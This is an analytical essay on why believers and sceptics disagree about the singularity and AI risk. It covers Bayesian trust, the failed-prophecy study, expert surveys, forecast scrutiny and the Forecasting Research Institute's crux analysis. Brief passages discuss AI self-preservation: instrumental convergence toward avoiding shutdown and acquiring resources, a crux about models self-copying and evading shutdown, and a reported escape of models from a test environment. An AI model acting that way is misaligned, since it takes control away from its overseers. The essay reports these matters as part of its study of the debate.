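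Sceptics were mostly wrong about what machines would be able to do (claim 1), which is little reason to dismiss an argument about research getting harder. Likewise, believers' missed dates are a reason to distrust the next date they predict, but not to ignore their measurements.

### How honest listeners come to distrust a critic

People can also lose trust in their critics without being biased. A commenter in the LessWrong thread said that Chollet's opinion should make readers who were impressed by his work think an intelligence explosion is less likely, and should make readers who already expected one trust his judgement about the future of AI less.

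For example, suppose a critic is equally likely to be reliable or contrarian. A reliable critic says "no" to 10 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones. A contrarian says "no" to 90 per cent of claims, whether true or false. Two listeners know all this and disagree only about whether a particular claim is true. The critic then says "no" to it.

| Listener's confidence in the claim before | Confidence after | Trust in the critic before | Trust after |
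|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 6% | 50% | 48% |

On 100 such occasions, the confident listener would expect to hear "no" 54 times, 45 from a contrarian and 9 from a reliable critic. After hearing "no", they would therefore put the chance that the critic is reliable at 17 per cent (9 out of 54). The doubtful listener expects reliable critics to say "no" most of the time, so hearing it gives them little reason to suspect a contrarian.

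Both listeners revise their odds on the claim by the same factor, five-ninths, so neither is being stubborn. But they no longer agree about the critic, which affects how they respond next time. If the critic then rejects an unrelated claim that the first listener also holds with 90 per cent confidence, that confidence falls only to 88 per cent, and the listener's trust in the critic drops to about 4 per cent. After a few more such rejections, the listener has a legitimate reason to stop listening to the critic.

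Believers may discount objections from people they expect to object whatever the evidence. Sceptics may likewise discount predictions of superintelligence from AI company employees if they suspect the employees would make them anyway. Hearing more opinions from the same people will not bring the two sides together. An argument is more useful if listeners can check its steps for themselves, because then it matters much less who made it.

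### Protecting a belief

Other resistance is motivated, in that people judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion. The legal scholar Dan Kahan studied a form of this that he calls identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change or the singularity has almost no effect on what happens, but people can lose friends and standing by holding an opinion their group rejects. They can therefore benefit personally from reasoning in defence of their group's view.

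In an experiment first released in 2013, Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of results. They told some participants it recorded whether a skin cream had cured rashes. They presented the same numbers to others as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin-cream table correctly. They read the gun table correctly much more often when the correct answer suited their politics. Their skill made them more divided, apparently because they used it to look for mistakes only in results they disliked.

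If this happens with AI, cleverness will not protect either side. But Kahan's experiment was about guns, and attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. In 2020 the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that such studies often cannot separate the effect of group loyalty from that of prior beliefs. Someone with good reasons to expect one answer will sensibly check the opposite answer more carefully. An outsider who sees a believer examine Chollet's essay more closely than Kurzweil's book cannot tell whether the reason is group loyalty or prior beliefs.

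Changes of definition are easier to observe. A Prospect article critical of the AI industry notes that supporters of AGI promise a machine that can do any cognitive task, but exclude empathy as soon as someone asks about it. A narrow definition is fine if people state it beforehand, but narrowing it after the machine falls short, or in order to announce success, is a way to avoid being wrong. Sceptics can do the same in reverse. Many people once took good chess as a sign of intelligence, then decided after Deep Blue's victory that it was only number-crunching. They may have learned something about chess, but people who revise the test every time a machine passes it can't be proved wrong either.

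Changing a forecast date is likewise a warning sign only when the forecaster does not mention the old date or explain what changed. A sceptic who repeatedly says that progress has stalled, and never mentions having said so before, deserves the same suspicion.

### What happened when a prophecy failed

Many people assume that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent, and some apply this to AI forecasters whose predicted dates prove wrong. The idea comes mainly from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers had secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman. She said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, the group had shunned publicity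 before that night, but afterwards it announced that its goodness had prevented the flood and eagerly sought converts.

Bunk reports that Festinger's papers became available to researchers in early 2025. Thomas Kelly used them in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. According to the book, no publication printed the letter that Martin's follower Charles Laughead sent out in August 1954, but one magazine printed it in September and another in October. Martin told the observers that her job until the flood was to gather new followers.

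The psychologists also seem to have interpreted similar events differently depending on when they occurred. They describe early December as a period with little recruiting, although Martin spent over an hour then explaining her prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. They present her hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of how vigorously the group was by then seeking converts.

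Riecken also influenced the group he was supposed to observe. Its members regarded him as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave a speech about why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message that the flood had been called off only after he said this.

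The new belief lasted a few days. The group broke up, and Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. Her followers later compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Other researchers who studied failed prophecies generally did not find the pattern Festinger described. Among Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, recruiting fell.

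Thomas Kelly may go too far in places. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens, and he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally took back the prophecy. SocraticGadfly quotes a news report that not everyone thinks the new evidence completely overturns the older work (*Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, 2025). Some scholars of religion maintain that groups often survive a failed prophecy, though surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that disappeared. Even so, the evidence no longer supports the confident claim that a failed prophecy typically strengthens belief.

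The claim had supporters on both sides of the AI dispute. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that Yudkowsky's own essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" relies on Festinger's book. The essay's main idea is that moderate members leave after a failure, which can make the remaining group more extreme even if nobody becomes more confident. Suppose five members are 90 per cent sure of a prediction and five are 50 per cent sure, an average of 70. The prediction fails, everyone's confidence drops by ten points, and the five doubters leave. The average is now 80 per cent, although each remaining member is less sure than before. A critic who looks only at the people still posting on a forum could easily conclude that the believers had become more confident.

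### Sceptics who do not engage

Sceptics often ridicule or diagnose believers instead of offering a counter-argument. The computer scientist Newport titled a piece *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, and one of his readers added that the industry's leaders were "sci-fi fanboys" with well-paid "cultists". The journalist Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, speaks of their "psychopathology". In a 2023 message quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker accused the people who worry about AI of a "bad epistemic habit" and of relying on "the theater of the imagination".

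Pinker argues that such people pile one doubtful assumption on another in a long chain of abstract reasoning, which is a fair warning about any chain like the six claims. But a reader who has just been told that they live in a theatre of the imagination is less likely to notice the argument.

Believers can be just as rude. Alexander wrote that Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable" and that he had wanted to watch him squirm on a stage. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* uses a label that invites comparison with climate change deniers. The journalist Singal, in *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, calls himself a sceptical user of AI but accuses some critics of "denialism" about what it can already do. His accusation is at least specific enough to test, because anyone can give the models the tasks that a critic says they cannot do.

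Another complaint is that sceptics have never encountered the arguments they reject. Commenters on the forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* were surprised that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing that he knew about "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. The AI would have these reasons even without the lust for domination that Pinker mocked.

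Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how common such gaps are. He emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. Of these, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term, while 21 per cent said they knew it well or fairly well. The paper's summary wrongly gives the 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all. People who knew the field's concepts were usually more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

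Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism, more than disagreement with the arguments does. His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Some participants probably knew the idea but not the term, because 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

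He also asked participants to read one of four short passages. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth, for comparison, was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. None of them clearly changed people's views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had some visible effect. The most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so each group lacked some knowledge that the other had. The survey was about catastrophe rather than accelerating progress, so it provides little evidence of how many experts have studied the case for claim 3.

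### Whom the media listen to

The linguist Emily Bender, who is known for calling language models "stochastic parrots", thinks journalists have made it hard for sceptics to be heard. After the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, she criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The Prospect article that quotes her argues that journalists believe people from the industry too readily, whether they promise wonders or predict disaster, and either ignore critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". In an interview for El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she added that the media take all-powerful machines for granted and ask only whether they will be good or bad.

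Others who study the press have made similar observations. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute said in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism in North Carolina, pointed to a lack of follow-up reports on whether the products worked. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from November 2026, opens with a warning from Meta's chief AI officer that "superintelligence is arriving". He was apparently reacting to a rival company's still unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

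But Bender made her complaint in a national newspaper and a well-known magazine, so editors are not shutting critics out altogether. People with quite different politics also feel ignored. The Blaze's *The New York Times is grasping at straws* (2026), a column on a conservative site, accuses the Times of promoting the fears of effective altruists and leaving "no room for criticism". When several camps each believe the press favours someone else, their impressions can't settle who is right. A researcher could test Bender's claim by recording whom a sample of articles quotes, how early, and whether the reporter challenges them.

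Journalists have good reason to interview people who work at AI companies, because those people have seen models that nobody outside has used and are well placed to describe what the newest systems can do. But that experience does not make them experts on how the economy will respond or how fast research can go, so a reporter who asks an engineer for the probability of human extinction should also ask how the engineer arrived at it.

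Bender's own account also leaves people out. She told El Español that those who fear AI and those who promote it tell the same story, in which all-powerful AI is inevitable and imminent. Many of the people she calls doomers do think it is imminent. But Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would be pointless if he thought it was inevitable.

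## How to separate an empirical claim from a commitment

Bender's account does not fit Yudkowsky because it merges two claims, that superintelligence is coming (claims 1 to 4) and that nobody can stop it (part of claim 6). Five questions help catch mistakes like this in any statement about the singularity, whether from a believer or a sceptic.

1. Which of the six claims does it make?
2. What quantity, date and probability does it give?
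3. What observation would lower that probability, and by how much?
4. Have past surprises changed the speaker's view in both directions?
5. Would the speaker hold the view if it brought no hope, status or income?

Questions 4 and 5 are about the speaker. A bad answer to either is a reason to give the speaker's opinion less weight, but rejecting the claim itself for that reason would be the genetic fallacy.

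### What the answers can reveal

Question 1 identifies statements that begin as a forecast and end as a value judgement. Someone might predict that AI will soon do most research and conclude that people should make way for it, but evidence for the prediction does not support the conclusion. Eden (2016) points out another ambiguity in *The Singularity Controversy*. Some people who predict a singularity mean superintelligent machines, while others mean people who use technology to amplify their own intelligence. Question 1 can be unfair to someone who was only being brief, so it helps to check what else they have written.

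Question 2 matters because a statement with no quantity, date or probability can never turn out to be wrong. But vagueness can also be honest. Someone who has no idea whether human-level AI will take ten years or a hundred is right not to name a year, though they could still give a wide range.

A forecast can be precise and still be impossible to test. In a 2001 talk published by the website Edge, Kurzweil predicted "20,000 years of progress" in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of 2001. He believed the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is only about 14,800. Nobody can check either figure, because nobody knows how to measure a year's worth of progress.

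Question 3 is about how a view depends on evidence. Suppose someone gives claim 3, the acceleration, a 30 per cent chance. They think AI progress has a 25 per cent chance of slowing over the next two years if the claim is true, and 75 per cent if it is false. By Bayes's rule, their estimate should fall to 12.5 per cent if progress slows and rise to about 56 per cent if it doesn't.

Some believers expect an intelligence explosion that starts without warning, so slow progress beforehand would hardly change their minds. This view is consistent and could be true. But if they discount slow progress as evidence, they should discount fast progress too.

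The same example explains question 4. The person should put the probability of a slowdown at 60 per cent, and the average of their two possible updated estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals the 30 per cent they started with. People who weigh evidence properly can't know in advance that it will strengthen their view. If every surprise in twenty years has made someone more confident, they have probably been ignoring some of the evidence, though the surprises may also have happened to point the same way. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's results in mathematics, exams and reading, so an honest participant would have shortened their timelines each time.

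A view that never changes is harder to interpret. Kurzweil said in 2001 that he still held roughly the dates from his 1980s book, which predicted that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for #321* of the Lex Fridman podcast, he was also still predicting, many years after *The Singularity Is Near*, that the singularity would come in 2045. Progress may have kept to the trend he expected, the surprises may have cancelled out, or he may have stopped looking for them. To find out, an interviewer could ask him which developments surprised him and how each affected his date.

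People may answer question 5 frankly. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could destroy humanity, thinks optimists and pessimists differ mainly in mood, and attributes his own concern to being "mildly depressed". He could still be right about the danger, even if his mood explains his concern.

Self-interest can also make people more accurate. Kurzweil said he began studying trends because most inventors fail by releasing a product at the wrong time. A bad short-term forecast could therefore have cost him money, but a bad forecast for 2045 carries no such penalty. Since nobody can observe what a speaker would believe if their circumstances were different, an action that involves a sacrifice, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation, is better evidence than anything people say about their own motives.

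### Five statements

In the 2001 talk, Kurzweil called ever faster progress "part of our destiny". This combines claims 3 and 6. By "singularity" he meant a merger of people and machines, so evidence that AI can do AI research would support only part of his claim. He gave no probability, and a slowdown would not refute the claim, because what is destined could still happen later.

But he also made claims that people can check. He put the human brain at 20 million billion calculations a second and expected $1,000 of computing to match it within about twenty years. In 2020 a $700 graphics card could do about 30 trillion at standard precision, so he was too optimistic by a factor of several hundred. In a 2006 interview with ACM Ubiquity, he said that the power of information technology was doubling every year and would grow a billionfold in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years gives a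 factor of only 34 million. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings, or an average of one every ten months, so the two figures are consistent only if the doublings speed up.

In Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil predicted that people would be able to multiply human intelligence "a billionfold" by the 2040s. Computing power per dollar can be measured, but nobody knows what it would mean for intelligence to be a billion times greater. Even if his hardware forecast comes true, it will be little evidence for his forecast about intelligence and no evidence of a destiny.

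OpenAI's forecast is easier to test because it puts dates on claim 2. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements, and was making strong progress towards "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

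OpenAI's definition of a research intern doesn't provide a clear test. It describes a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the company's figure of 3.1 workdays shows how much work it gives to AI agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If OpenAI also judges its 2028 goal by its own measurements, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has succeeded.

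The forecast also lacks a probability. A company can sensibly set a deadline it has only a one-in-three chance of meeting, because the date helps managers plan, and missing it would be no surprise. But if OpenAI privately puts the chance at 90 per cent, missing the deadline should change the company's view of how hard AI research is to automate.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did give a probability, of more than 10 per cent, that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Nolan's report includes no calculation behind the estimate. The estimate goes beyond claim 4, since superintelligence could arrive without killing anyone. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe suggests an answer to question 3. If researchers developed such a plan and it survived serious testing, his estimate should fall, and the size of the drop would show how much the estimate had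 depended on the lack of a plan.

A probability alone also doesn't show how much the speaker knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a die. We have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. We might therefore put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but it could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, because we haven't seen the other sides. Lohn similarly divides an expert's opinion into evidence for an outcome, evidence against it, and what is unknown. The probability in the table is the evidence for the outcome divided by the total evidence for and against it.

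| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability | For + unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Catastrophe, according to a well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe, according to an expert who knows very little | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Both experts would answer "25 per cent", but new evidence should change the second one's mind much more easily. Lohn therefore recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. This is a good addition to question 2, though the answers are still subjective. The method also gives no probability when there is no evidence on either side, and governments may have to act even then.

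Sceptics make unconditional statements too. Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance". He was discussing tasks where AI has to learn by imitating people because there is no good information about the right outcome. For those tasks, he was in effect saying "never", without giving a date or a probability. A well-tested law can justify a "never", as when physicists rule out perpetual-motion machines, but there is no such law about imitation.

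A 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg is a counterexample. It tested formulas that imitated how 29 clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from a personality test. The formulas were fitted only to the psychologists' judgements, not to the correct diagnoses, yet most were slightly more accurate than the person they imitated because they applied the same reasoning more consistently. Acemoglu's statement is therefore too strong, but a weaker one, that imitation alone won't take AI far above the best people, is still plausible and would be a real obstacle to claim 4.

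The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another sceptic, publishes dated predictions and scores them every January. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has headings for what he nearly got wrong and for surprises he had missed eight years earlier, which is what to look for under question 4. His newer predictions run to 1 January 2036. In one, he expects Waymo and Zoox to determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and names how often humans have to intervene as the key measure. Anyone scoring this in 2036 will also need to know what rate counts as success.

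In 2026, Brooks announced in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he was retiring his long tables of predictions from 2018. He explained that few dates were left to score and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected. A forecaster could retire predictions to hide mistakes, but Brooks did so openly and kept his yearly reviews of three sets of technologies.

Applying question 1 to Brooks's record shows its main limit. His predictions about cars and robots are relevant to claim 1, that people can build human-level AI, but hardly to claim 3. He also notes in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that none of them covers anything beyond the ten years. Even a perfect score in 2036 would therefore be weak evidence against a singularity in 2045.

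### Serious and "pulp" singularities

Eden separates scientific hypotheses about the singularity from "pulp" ones by what they predict. He finds that every careful account includes acceleration, superintelligence and a sharp break in history. The pulp versions come from films such as *The Terminator*, in which malevolent machines hunt people down. Serious authors worry more that an indifferent superintelligence might harm us in pursuit of some other goal, much as people destroy an anthill to build a motorway.

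This distinction is useful against critics who think that refuting a film also refutes Good or Chalmers. Eden's three components also help with question 1, because someone can accept two and reject the third. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no sharp break. He argues that the next step need not matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity.

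Eden's distinction doesn't show whether someone holds a view because of evidence. A prediction that hostile robots will attack by 2040 would be silly but easy to test, while a person could believe in an indifferent superintelligence with complete devotion. Eden also concentrates on bad arguments for dismissing the risks of AI, but exaggerated claims by believers need the same scrutiny.

### Are some questions beyond evidence?

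The five questions would be of limited use if Fisher and Severini were right about what divides the two sides. They argue that the dispute depends on three questions whose answers are "not liable to scientific proof": whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, what time frame suits predictions about technology, and whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. They are right that the answers can't be proved, but forecasts about the economy or the climate can't be proved in advance either, so it is more useful to ask how much evidence can help with each of the three.

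Evidence can help most with the shape of growth. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds, in which innovations appear faster than bottlenecks, at the same rate, or more slowly. These correspond roughly to an *r* above, at or below 1 in the growth model, and economists have begun to estimate *r*. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep growth steady, research effort would then have to double every 13 years, a rise of about 5.5 per cent a year. Researchers can measure both rates, but they can't yet observe whether the pattern will hold once machines do most of the research.

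Whether non-biological intelligence is possible involves two questions, what machines can do and whether they truly understand anything. Experiments may never settle the second, but claims 1 to 4 depend only on the first. Fisher and Severini describe the "frame problem", the problem of how a mind picks out the relevant facts without checking every irrelevant one, as a possible fundamental obstacle. This problem is partly about performance, which can be tested, for example by seeing whether an AI agent looking for a fault in a million lines of code finds the few lines that matter.

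Recognising general intelligence is harder, because a system can do well on one set of tests and badly on another. Eden discusses a proposed solution by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define an agent's intelligence as

Υ = Σ 2<sup>−*K*</sup> × *V*

where the sum runs over every possible environment. *V* is how well the agent does in an environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. The definition covers people, animals and machines alike, but no general procedure can calculate *K*. In practice, researchers have to use a broad range of tests and argue about which ones to include.

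Fisher and Severini's thesis is strongest on time frames. Acemoglu refused to forecast the effects of AI more than ten years ahead, while Kurzweil extends his curve back to the Big Bang. Researchers could test such methods on the past, for instance by fitting a trend to data up to 1990 and checking its predictions for 2000, 2010 and 2020. This would show how quickly each method loses accuracy, but not which history to extrapolate, since coal extraction, transistor counts and the evolution of brains give different trends. How much attention distant possibilities deserve also depends partly on values.

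### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion than Fisher and Severini. They found that people who disagree about the risks of AI mostly disagree about cause and effect, which research can investigate, and much less about moral values.

One study used language models to analyse 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, up to April 2025. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and value judgements. On human extinction, the models found 26 optimistic conclusions and 43 pessimistic ones. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, of which 1,072 contained a real disagreement. The models then looked for the earliest premise on which each pair conflicted.

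The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that engineers can control how AI behaves through its design. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought controlling superintelligence is impossible, partly because modern AI emerges from a training process nobody fully understands. Many other disagreements were also about whether designers can anticipate what a complex system will do. Disagreements about extinction began with a causal premise, a forecast or a definition much more often than one would expect from how common such premises were in the arguments. Disagreements about jobs were mainly about whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies, which destroyed many jobs but created many more.

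These results are less reliable than they look. All the pairs about extinction come from 69 conclusions, and each pessimistic one could appear in up to 26 pairs. The labels are also uncertain, since the models classified the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy as factual, though it is largely about what causes AI to behave as it does. Earlier work by Koçak and colleagues found that language models too often attribute disagreements to differences over causes.

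The finding about values may also overstate how much the guests agree. Across all the AI topics, guests left more than 90 per cent of their moral premises unstated, and the language models inferred premises that would make the arguments coherent. For instance, they attributed to Yampolskiy the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. If the models fill such gaps with conventional values, a guest who secretly welcomed humanity's replacement by machines might be recorded as sharing the other guests' values.

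Truong and colleagues studied the reasons people gave, without assuming that the speakers were sincere. Someone who believes in superintelligence out of hope, or rejects it out of pride, will still talk about causes on a podcast. The study therefore helps with questions 1 to 3 but not 4 and 5.

Evidence could reduce the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Before releasing a model, developers could publish a list of the behaviours they expect, with probabilities, and outside testers could record any behaviours the list missed. If the lists improved as models became more capable, that would support LeCun's view that engineers can control AI through design. If testers kept finding dangerous behaviours that nobody had predicted, that would support Yampolskiy's view.

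## What organised disagreement has achieved, and how to conduct it

A test can settle a dispute like the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy only if both sides say beforehand what each result would mean. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design and carry out a study together to settle their dispute. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with the term.

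Experts and superforecasters discussed existential risk for four months in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. In April and May 2023, the institute ran a new project on disagreement about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

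### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptical group had 11 members, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of 11 researchers, many of them in AI safety, whom the institute expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent.

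Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Participants also argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

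The table shows the groups' median forecasts.

| Question | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
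| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI displaces people as the main force that determines the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The debate explains only part of this small change in the forecasts of catastrophe. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

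Misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of the other group's case closely matched what that group had written. However, some still felt misunderstood, and a person can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

The last three rows of the table cover the questions closest to the singularity. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people at almost all cognitive work this century, which is close to claim 1, that people can build human-level AI. But the concerned group expected AI to have as much power over people by 2045 as people had over other species in 2023. The median sceptic expected this four centuries later, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

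The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even if AI could do 95 per cent of cognitive work, important tasks might remain that only people could do, as happened with self-driving cars. AI would also need physical abilities to gain control of resources, and it might run out of useful training data. People might also choose not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group.

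The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included lesser disasters, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable. The concerned group put the chance of at least one such outcome at 40 per cent, and the sceptics at 30. But the concerned group placed almost all of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it later. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed, which also separates a singularity from a slow transfer of power to machines. Nobody has a record of accurate thousand-year forecasts, though, so the similar totals may mean little.

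### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The institute then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and thinks a certain event has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. Their estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent if the event happens and rise to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. The weighted average of the two is the original 25 per cent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7).

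The score, called the "value of information", measures how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when it is 50 per cent. With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 0.81 at 25 per cent, 0.34 at 6.2 per cent and 0.88 at 29.7 per cent. The person's uncertainty therefore falls from 0.81 to an average of 0.77 (0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.88), or by about 5 per cent. A crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

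This example matches what Rosenberg and colleagues found for the concerned group, in which the median participant's best crux would remove about 5 per cent of their uncertainty. The median sceptic's best crux would remove about 10 per cent, but sceptics had much less uncertainty to begin with. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. A very confident person therefore cannot expect to change their mind much, however open they are to evidence.

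A good crux for one person may not reduce disagreement between two people, so the institute also calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between them. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. A positive answer requires all three abilities, so the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026 would not be enough to settle the question.

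For the typical pair of opponents, whom the institute calls Blake and Yael, the figures were as follows.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

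Bad news would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Good news, which both consider more likely, would bring them closer. The average of the two gaps, weighted by a combined probability of 22 per cent for the bad news, is about 21.7 points. The institute measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and reported a slightly larger reduction, of 5.35 per cent, to 21.48 points. On either measure, about 95 per cent of the disagreement would remain.

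The best question achieved so little for several reasons. Events over seven years can settle only part of a forecast that runs to 2100, and Blake's estimate was too low to move far. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of. Some popular topics, including whether the American economy would grow by 4 per cent a year until 2030, were irrelevant to the median member of each group.

Another shared crux was whether the compute needed to match the best result on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month. This crux was closer to claim 3, that AI progress accelerates. Both groups would take such a drop as a sign that AI was improving itself, but neither thought it likely.

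By contrast, very rapid economic growth would divide people further. Ten participants thought that a year of 15 per cent growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four expected no difference. Some saw such growth as a warning of dangerous AI, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful systems. Even growth that fast might therefore not settle the argument about danger.

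Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The concerned group would cut its estimate from 25 to 6 per cent if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs. The median sceptic would not change their estimate in response, but would raise it to 1 per cent if the typical superforecaster reached 5 per cent.

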